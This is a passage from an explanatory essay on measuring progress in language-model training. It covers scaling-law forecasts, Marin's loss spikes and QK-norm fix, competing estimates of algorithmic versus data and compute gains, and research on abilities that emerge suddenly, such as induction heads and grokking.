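These extrapolations cover a factor of two or three, compared with 300 for Delphi and at least 1,000 for GPT-4. They also start from the first part of the run they predict, so developers must complete a good part of the training before they can use them to decide whether to continue a run or which recipe to scale up. Some recipes also became unstable beyond about 4,000 hours, which an early curve might not show.

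Microsoft AI reports that its reinforcement learning improved scores "log-linearly" over thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of training raises scores by about the same amount. That also fits Khatri's curve, whose middle is almost a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Steady improvement therefore gives little information about where scores will level off.

### What staff do during a run

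Marin's retrospectives show how much of the outer loop can continue after training starts. The team began training its first large model, with 8 billion weights, without fully knowing the best recipe, and planned to change the recipe along the way. Marin calls this the "Tootsie Roll" process. The team trained its next model, with 32 billion weights, the same way, mostly scaling up the earlier recipe.

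Staff watch the loss and the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient as the square root of the sum of all the squared slopes. A sudden rise in the norm often comes just before a loss spike. Many teams cap the norm. With a cap of 0.2, a gradient with a norm of 1.0 shrinks to a fifth of its size but keeps its direction. If a spike does serious damage, staff can go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state. They often resume with a lower learning rate, because steps that are too large are a common cause of spikes.

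The 32-billion-weight model had many more loss spikes than the 8-billion-weight one, but the loss recovered after each of them. In a log from the time, Marin staff explain that they also took comfort from how far the model was ahead of their other test models for the compute used. They tried gentler measures first, and Marin's retrospective on the run records what happened:

| Training step | Change | Result |
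|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Limited any weight update far larger than recent ones | Spikes continued, perhaps less severe |
| Restart from 80,000 | Rebuilt the optimizer's record of past updates | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| Restart from 80,000 | Replaced AdamW with Muon | Loss eventually began to climb |
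| Restart from 80,000 | Added QK-norm to the attention layers | Spikes stopped |

The team also had the program skip unusually large updates. For several thousand steps, the team accidentally switched off the limit on updates, which may have made things worse. By step 80,000, the spikes continued no matter what the team did.

Adding QK-norm changed the architecture mid-run. The team kept the existing weights, added the normalization and gradually raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps. Marin had left QK-norm out because its 8-billion-weight model and a trial with 70 billion weights were both stable without it. The team admits to some "hubris" in that choice. Size alone can't have caused the trouble, since the 70-billion-weight trial was larger than the 32-billion-weight run. That run also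 used different data and much larger batches than the 8-billion-weight one, and Marin didn't isolate the cause.

The forecast would not have helped with a run like this, because scaling laws describe runs that stay stable. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also assumes stability when it applies the formula to "properly-trained" models.

Later in the run, the training loss suddenly shifted to a new level while the loss on separate test text did not change. The team attributed the shift to a change in the training text rather than in the model. Their program shuffled the data by jumping a fixed distance through it, which could put long stretches of similar text together. The team had also found test questions from GSM8K in the training mixture. They went back to step 160,000 and repeated the last 32,000 steps with a better shuffle and different mathematics text. The repeat added about 1.07 trillion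 tokens of training, a sixth of what went into the finished model.

Marin's 2026 run went more smoothly. The model had 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active, and trained on 18 trillion tokens. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), from Open Athena, which Marin joined in 2025, announced a prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark for predicting text. In early September, Hall said the run was going "almost boringly well" and in line with predictions.

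The recipe still changed during training, and Dial (2026) marks five changes on the loss curve in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. The staff changed how the chips exchange data between experts, altered the data mixture twice, and lengthened the training passages from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. Longer passages need more computation, so using them only late in training saves compute, and lengthening them is better seen as a stage of the recipe than as a repair. The new model had QK-norm from the start. Pretraining finished on November 5, almost four weeks before the date Open Athena had announced.

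### What people can fix in advance

Marin's repeated final phase makes a useful test of how much a loss formula can foresee. Both attempts started from the same weights and trained for the same number of steps on the same schedule. N and D were identical, so a formula fitted in advance would give them the same loss. These were some of their scores:

| Test | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
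| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.9 | 74.7 |
| WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 82.4 | 79.5 |

The average rose by about two points, while programming and school mathematics rose by 13 and 14. The leaked questions had lowered the GSM8K score, which explains some of the gain. Better shuffling and a new source of Python code probably contributed too. Marin's staff discovered the problems with mathematics only when they tested the finished first attempt.

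By contrast, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that loss on held-out text was enough to predict average benchmark performance, whether a model had trained on repeated text or on paraphrases. But that experiment varied how often the models saw their text and how it was worded, while Marin's two attempts also differed in which mathematics and code they included. Loss seems to predict a model's general performance well when the mix of subjects stays about the same, but to predict individual skills poorly when the mix changes.

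Developers can set the total loss of a stable pretraining run quite precisely before it begins, by choosing N and D from a surface they have measured. Small experiments on the data mixture also let them strengthen or weaken particular skills, as the Allen Institute did with its midtraining text. They are much less able to predict how good the model will be at a given skill or when during training it will acquire that skill, since skills can appear abruptly.

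## Measuring what each kind of change was worth

A loss forecast predicts the effect of adding compute while the recipe stays fixed. Between model generations, developers both change the recipe and add compute, and several groups have tried to separate the two effects. By their estimates, better recipes cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 1.6 to about 10 each year. The groups disagree even more about what produces this reduction.

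### Reading a gain off two curves

Developers usually report the compute-equivalent gain from an ablation as one number, such as 1.2. One number is enough only if the gain is the same in small and large runs.

On a chart with logarithmic scales, a recipe's reducible loss falls in a nearly straight line as compute rises. A new recipe's gain at a given loss is the horizontal distance between its line and the old recipe's. The gain is constant if the lines are parallel, but scale-dependent if the new line is steeper, growing as runs get larger.

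Suppose the old recipe's reducible loss falls as C^(−0.10), where C is compute. One new recipe has the same exponent, and another has an exponent of −0.125. In a test against an old-recipe run of 10¹⁸ operations, both new recipes need half the compute:

| Compute used by the old recipe | Gain with the same exponent | Gain with the steeper exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 2 |
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 5 |
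| 10²³ | 2 | 20 |

The steeper recipe's gain grows as C^0.2, because 1 − 0.10/0.125 = 0.2. The test at 10¹⁸ shows no difference between the two recipes. If a company adopted the steeper recipe and then increased C 100,000-fold, anyone comparing its models with the old recipe would record a tenfold improvement in design over that period, even though the design had stayed the same.

### An estimate from published models

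In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They modified the Chinchilla formula so that the effective number of weights and tokens grows by a constant percentage every year, which means a newer model counts as larger and better trained than an older one of the same size. Then they fitted the formula to the losses of about 230 models, published between 2012 and 2023, on standard collections of text.

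Extended over 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000 times. (Later papers often date the same figure from 2012, when the dataset begins.) Training compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, so on a logarithmic scale it accounts for somewhat under two-thirds of the combined growth. The team also split the improvement in loss among the factors, averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this method, compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement. Between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3, larger models and more text accounted for 93% of it.

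Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000 figure literally, since they never saw a gain of even 10,000 times between two actual models. Their formula also works only if the lines are parallel, but some improvements may fade in larger models and others appear only there. The formula also can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

Another problem is that the formula assumes every developer in a given year has an equally good recipe. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that recipes differ between labs, and that a lab decides how much text to train on after seeing how well its recipe works in small runs. If the labs with the best recipes also use the most text, some of the recipe's effect is attributed to the text, and algorithmic progress looks slower than it was. If labs with better recipes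 use less text because they need less to win, progress looks faster than it was. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

It's hard to know which case applies, but one comparison suggests an overestimate. The exponent for text was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit to published models. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. With the larger exponent, efficiency would double about every six years. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho's team attributed the difference to the sizes of the models in its dataset.

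Ho has since called the criticism potentially devastating in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, but still thinks progress is fast. The newsletter's best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 estimate, it covers post-training as well as pretraining. It is based partly on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses benchmark scores instead of loss and gives about 6-fold a year by its main method. Direct comparisons between pairs of models are much noisier. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, the rate would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold a year.

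A gain of 10 times a year would compound to almost a million-fold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The newsletter's question is how a gain that large is possible when the two models look so similar on paper.

### Rebuilding the gain from experiments

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000 by testing the changes themselves. Working mostly at MIT, they started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one part at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the result needed to reach the same loss:

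| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the values before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| A gated activation function (SwiGLU) instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

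The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate gains. The team reverted four parts at once to make a "retro" transformer. Based on that product, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. The team then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before transformers, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

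The researchers suspect that parts of a recipe are adapted to one another, so that putting one old part into a modern model does more damage than replacing the whole set. Developers who multiply gains from separate ablations will therefore tend to overstate the total. The size of the shortfall is less certain, because 1.33 comes from lines fitted through many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 instead of 1.33, and 5.9 instead of 7.9.

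Even including generous estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts designs (2x), better data (3x) and better tokenizers (about 1.6x), the total gain at this small scale is about 76x, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000x.

The team then trained transformers of up to 29 million weights and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. Loss fell faster with compute for the transformers, with a fitted exponent of −0.093 against −0.067 for the LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By the rule in the earlier example, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. Using AdamW instead of plain gradient descent made little difference to the exponent, so the gain from AdamW seems to be the same at every size.

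**The Chinchilla correction.** Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between weights and text was nearly right for the model sizes they tested and grew more wrong beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute that the corrected rule saves, and it gives these gains:

| Compute | Gain from the corrected rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
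| 10²⁴ | 18 |

A lab comparing the two rules at 10²⁰ operations could easily have missed the difference. The formula uses DeepMind's original constants, and with Besiroglu's corrected ones the gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations drops from 3.7 to about 2.3.

On the trend the team adopted, notable models in 2023 used about 1.3 × 10²² operations. Extending the curves to that point gives factors of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule, 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and about 2.6 for everything else, which multiply to 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of this total and the Chinchilla correction for another 16%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The researchers suggest that data selection, tokenizers, many small untested changes or errors in the exponents could explain the difference.

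### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest transformer run used 40 training tokens per weight and took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the usual estimate. The 2023 figure is about 65,000 times larger. The run was also far from producing a useful model. At a total loss of 5.3, where the team measured the gain of 7.9, a model typically gives the right next token a probability of about one in 200.

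Small errors in the exponents matter a great deal over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they changed only the exponent. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests, so the 88% share is more trustworthy than the total.

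An earlier version of the paper extended the curves to about 10²³ operations, which gave a total of over 20,000, almost exactly the number to be explained. Epoch AI's newsletter called this a heroic extrapolation, over about five orders of magnitude. The close match was partly luck, because the total depends heavily on the endpoint and the exponents.

The LSTM line may also be too flat, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while few have published on scaling LSTMs. The team tuned learning rates for both, but acknowledges that a thorough search at every size might find a better LSTM recipe and shrink the gap with transformers. Something similar happened with plain gradient descent, which people long considered far worse than Adam for training transformers, until later work found that the right settings close most of the gap.

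A slight difference in slope can matter too. The team describes the exponents of the modern and retro transformers, −0.093 and −0.089, as nearly the same. If the difference is real and both trends are extended from 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10²² operations, like the others, it would nearly double the gain from the small changes, though they would still be a minor part of the total.

The allowance of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs is probably too low for large runs. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, reports that a model with 17.5 billion weights was over 7 times as compute-efficient as its conventional equivalent. This fits the K2 Team's comparison of a sparse model with a conventional one. Forethought's 2026 review, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites another estimate of 20 times and notes that both gains keep growing with compute.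 Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the 3,360 to about 12,000. But a total for 2023 shouldn't include the whole gain, because these designs are newer and better tuned than what most developers had that year.

Ho and colleagues used a statistical fit to reach a different estimate of the transformer's gain, about 7 times, or a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. They compared transformers with every other kind of model in their dataset, including many well-tuned late designs, and assumed that the transformer reduces loss by a fixed percentage. In their fit, the gain hardly changes between 10²² and 10²⁵ operations. The experiments are better evidence that the gain grows, because they measured that growth directly, at least over the range they cover. They provide less evidence about the size of the gain in a frontier model.

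### The rate depends on the starting point

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of algorithmic improvement can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers in which each generation uses the same recipe and more compute than the one before. The recipe's efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but for the same models the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2.

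The rate of progress measured against an LSTM is large because it depends on how much compute that obsolete design would need to match each new generation, and the LSTM's disadvantage grows with every increase in scale. Nobody would train that LSTM, so a company judging whether its research is working would get a more useful comparison from its own last recipe, trained with the compute it has now.

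The zero rate depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts gives a fixed gain of 2. If the gain grows with compute, as newer studies suggest, the rate against an ordinary transformer would be positive as well, though the improvement would still come from applying one design to larger runs.

A time trend fitted to published models can include some of this growth. Compute rose steadily from year to year, so a fit that uses parallel lines can attribute the widening gap between old and new designs to the passage of time. Critics of this reading note that the dataset includes models of different sizes from the same year, which in principle lets the fit separate compute from time. But Ho's team listed the close correlation between the two as a limitation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too few starting models of widely different sizes to test for scale dependence.

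### How much of it is better data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, the gains left after accounting for compute, comes from better data. In Millidge's view, only a few changes to algorithms have had a massive effect, chiefly reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and the introduction of midtraining, and both depend on their datasets. Millidge counts QK-norm, finer-grained experts and perhaps the Muon optimizer as minor.

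Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model family from China. It performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, although the two have nearly the same architecture and training setup. Millidge credits datasets that are larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure. The comparison isn't controlled, because a larger dataset also means more compute, but spending on data also supports this explanation. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, and as far as Millidge could tell, most of it came from the large labs.

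The writer of an online post about Millidge's essay cited the MIT experiments as support. The total gain in those experiments fell short of the 22,000 by a factor of a few, and the writer attributed the gap to data. Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, replied that the team had not claimed this, and the writer corrected the post. The paper measures gains in loss, which is a poor guide to gains in ability, and the remaining gap could have many causes. The 22,000 also comes from loss on fixed texts, so it may include little of the data progress that Millidge has in mind. A model trained on exercises that resemble a benchmark can improve greatly on that benchmark without predicting Wikipedia any better.

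### A grid of recipes and datasets

Millidge proposed training an old recipe and a new one on both old and new data to see where the gains came from. Researchers published such an experiment in September 2026, and Gundlach and colleagues cite it in the current version of their paper. It used one representative open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and paired every recipe with every collection, for 49 combinations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections ran from OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) to UltraFineWeb (a heavily filtered web crawl).

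The researchers trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget they looked for the best balance between the number of weights and the number of training tokens, and they tuned learning rates on a few small cases. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because each dataset has its own irreducible loss and comparing losses would have been unfair.

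At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was worth a 3.7-fold increase. The researchers concluded that data contributed 3.24 times as much as model design. They also reported that the two effects were mostly independent, since adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores across the grid.

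But the gains don't multiply. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is 44, whereas changing both at once saved compute at a rate of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years. How much credit each side gets therefore depends on which change comes first:

| Order of the changes | Gain from data | Gain from the model recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0 | About 1.25 |
| Recipe first | About 4 | 3.7 |

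In the first case data accounted for nearly all of the gain, and in the second the two contributed almost equally. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale attributes about 70% of the gain to data. So the experiment supports Millidge's claim for small models, though less strongly than the two separate gains suggest.

Additive test scores are consistent with the smaller joint gain if scores don't rise evenly with compute. The joint gain may also be smaller because newer recipes help less in small runs. With new data and a new recipe, a model needs only about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations to match one trained with the old data and recipe at 10¹⁹.

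The researchers raise several doubts of their own:

- Many model changes, such as mixture-of-experts and stability fixes, matter mainly because they make much larger runs possible. A test at 10¹⁹ operations gives them little or no credit for that.
- Results depend on the benchmark. The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because its patents, legal opinions and code don't help with general questions in English.
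- Almost all the collections are different selections from the same web crawl, so the experiment says nothing about synthetic text or exercises written by experts.
- Learning-rate tuning was limited, and most cells of the grid had a single run. OLMo 2 came with recommended settings for small models, which the older recipes mostly lacked.

Better filtering may also matter less as models grow. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers trained models on the best 3%, 10% or 30% of a web collection, or on all of it. The strictest filter worked best with little compute, and progressively looser ones worked best as compute increased. The shift was much slower when they trained a model of fixed size for longer, which is closer to how developers train their main models. In the experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), compute far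 exceeded the available text, and large models that trained for long enough did better with no filtering.

The MIT team cites a larger comparison of datasets, which suggests that some of the data gain persists with more compute. At 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the comparison's new collection was reportedly ten times better. That is close to the 12-fold gain in the grid, at up to a thousand times the compute.

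### What made nanochat so much cheaper

One version of nanochat cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did in 2019. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms, such as architecture and optimizer | 5 |
| Software tuned to the chips | 2.5 |

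Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in operations per dollar over seven years. Byrnes chose the other factors as plausible values that multiply to 600, so the table shows that a modest role for algorithms is consistent with the fall in cost, but not that it is correct. The table roughly agrees with the later grid experiment, in which data also contributed more than model design.

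Byrnes estimates that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from the transformer itself. Readers objected that the MIT paper tested only about six changes, whereas reports on models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 describe dozens more. One of them, Muon, may alone be worth about a factor of 2. A co-author replied that the paper covered the period up to the first half of 2023, before most of these changes existed. Byrnes raised an earlier estimate to account for the additional changes.

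In another exchange, a commenter pointed out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter credited algorithms, arguing that this large gain involved no distillation or benchmark-like data. Byrnes noted that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, which could also explain the gain. Without an experiment that swaps the datasets, nobody can say which explanation is right.

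The commenter was more successful on software. Large training runs used about 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019. Later published runs mostly used between 38% and 55%. Engineers work hard on efficiency, but much of that work only offsets the difficulty of coordinating more chips. Counting that work as algorithmic progress and the additional chips as compute counts the same improvement twice.

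### Design, compute and their interaction

The annual rates are easier to compare side by side:

| Estimate | What it covers | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores of released models | About 6 times |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | About 10 times |
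| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated, compared with an LSTM | 2.1 times |
| Grid of recipes and datasets | Easy benchmarks, up to 10¹⁹ operations | 1.57 times |
| Byrnes | Cost of GPT-2's abilities, without hardware | About 1.9 times |

Estimated rates of efficiency progress are higher for released models than for controlled experiments and small models. Some of that gap may be real, since released models use proprietary data, post-training and far more compute. Some of it probably comes from selection, tuning to benchmarks and outsiders' poor estimates of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5x a year, and finds that this rate contributes more uncertainty to its takeoff forecasts than any other input.

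The evidence suggests that compute accounts for the largest share of progress in frontier models. Besides Ho's estimate of 60% to 95%, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) used benchmark scores to separate the effects of compute, methods that all developers share and advantages particular to one company. Compute for the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, while shared methods were worth only a 7.5- to 11-fold increase. In one comparison of smaller models, however, better methods made up for a reduction in compute, and scores rose slightly from 16.6% to 18.0%.

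These splits treat compute and design as separate contributions, but the MIT experiments suggest that much of the gain came from the two together. At 10¹⁶ operations, the recipe changes they covered gave only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would have given over ten years. At 2023 levels of compute, the same changes gave a 3,360-fold gain, so scaling up made them 168 times as valuable. The transformer and the added compute would each have produced much less progress without the other.

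*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and doubling A adds nothing. Doubling T to 20 instead raises capability to 400. Real gains don't follow this formula strictly, since the transformer beat the LSTM even in tiny runs. But if the formula is roughly right, new algorithms would soon help a lab less if it stopped adding compute.

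None of these experiments measures post-training, where much recent progress has come from. The MIT team cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about 10 times as much pretraining compute on some benchmarks, but that one-time comparison doesn't show how the gain changes with scale. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning works very poorly below a certain model size, which would make its gains depend strongly on scale, but concedes that nobody has produced a clean curve of this relationship. Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on post-training, and its results also depend on earlier pretraining and data choices.

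All of these controlled comparisons of old and new recipes were also far smaller than a frontier run. The largest runs in the data grid used 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/200,000 of the compute used to pretrain the K2 flagship. Repeating the 49 combinations once each at 10²³ operations would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the flagship's pretraining compute, and would test only one budget.

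## Sudden skills inside a single run

The strongest case for gradient descent as a driver of progress rests on abilities that appear suddenly, whereas estimates of algorithmic progress treat ability as rising smoothly with compute and better recipes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. Skills can also appear abruptly partway through a single training run, at a point nobody planned. If such jumps are large and common, gradient descent can change the pace of progress by itself.

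### Induction heads

The best-known example comes from Anthropic, where Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. An induction head lets a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. Two attention heads in different layers work together:

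1. The head in the earlier layer copies into each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for positions whose record matches the current token, "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, but it can also make predictions worse. After two mentions of Mrs Dursley in the opening of *Harry Potter*, models that had acquired induction heads were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

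To measure how well a model uses earlier text, the team compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the gap was under 0.15. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of the run in both small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't chain two heads, never formed them, and their gap never grew much.

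No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with the jump, and small models trained on a different dataset went through it too. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced the models' use of earlier text, which is good evidence that the heads caused the improvement. For the largest models, the team had only about 15 snapshots per run and no removal tests, so the evidence is correlational.

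People could still influence when the ability appeared. When the team changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token, deeper models acquired the ability sooner, and one-layer models acquired it too.

### Slow changes behind a sudden result

In grokking, a network quickly gets its training examples right, fails on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right too. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out exactly what small transformers learn when they grok modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face.

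On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network turns each number into an angle, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. To add the angles, the network uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which need only multiplication and addition. Nobody taught it this method.

Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. The network first memorizes the training sums, then gradually builds the rotation mechanism, and finally removes the memorized answers. The weights change continuously throughout, although the test results seem to jump.

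Other small-scale studies have found similar internal changes before a jump. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks. The loss barely improved over large ranges of compute, then dropped abruptly, and useful internal features had formed during the flat stretch. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), the attention patterns of shallow transformers improved gradually before the loss fell. So a developer might get some warning of a jump, but would need to know which internal feature to watch. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), internal and outward changes can differ in timing and abruptness.

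### Language models and reinforcement learning

Researchers later looked for abrupt learning in ordinary language models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied five sizes of Pythia, a public family of models with saved checkpoints. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random starts each. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits.

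The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied from one random start to another. All the models with 160 million or 410 million weights learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

The researchers then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had the skill and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. The earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. The rest of its network was therefore nearly ready, and what it lacked was attention to the right parts of the text. Each test used a single example, but the researchers report that the findings also hold with several.

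Kangaslahti and colleagues searched for jumps without choosing skills to test in advance. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), they grouped examples whose loss fell at the same time. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, this separated the digit positions. When they also split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights had moved, they found another group, examples that required carrying a digit, which did not show up in the plain loss curves.

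Reinforcement learning can produce an even sharper jump. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented programming puzzles based on an old Flash game, in a syntax that no model could have met in pretraining. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. The team tried three ways of rewarding it:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
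| Credit only for a fully correct program | No learning, since every attempt scored zero |
| Credit for each test case passed | Early gains that stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no full solutions |
| Partial credit first, then credit only for full solutions | About 450 steps with under 1% solved, then a sudden climb to nearly 100% |

Gradient descent found the strategy at a time nobody had chosen, but only after people had designed a warm-up that made some attempts score better than others.

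### Jumps that come from the score

Some apparent jumps come from the scoring method. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that an all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p²⁰:

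| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 35.8% |

From each row to the next, the model gets one more step right on average, but its success rate on the whole task roughly triples. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 such tasks, the model with 0.80 per-step accuracy would score zero about 31% of the time and seem to lack the ability.

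Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, exact-match scores jumped as the models grew. When the team scored the same answers by how far they were from the correct ones, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the abilities that others had labeled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures.

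But changing the score doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to correct answers on MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, and found that it still rose abruptly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that fits both findings. They trained small transformers on addition, using hundreds of random starts, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the split remained under a continuous, loss-based score. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trains one model at each size will see a sudden jump at the first size where the run happens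 to succeed. The skill became possible with two attention heads per layer or with three layers, well below the sizes at which most runs learned it.

The dispute is also about definition. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if its improvement looks smooth under a score that gives partial credit. The rise from 1% to 36% matters to someone who needs all 20 steps done correctly, whatever it is called. But a developer who had tracked accuracy per step could have predicted it, so a jump like this isn't evidence that gradient descent suddenly produced something new.

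### How many jumps make a smooth curve

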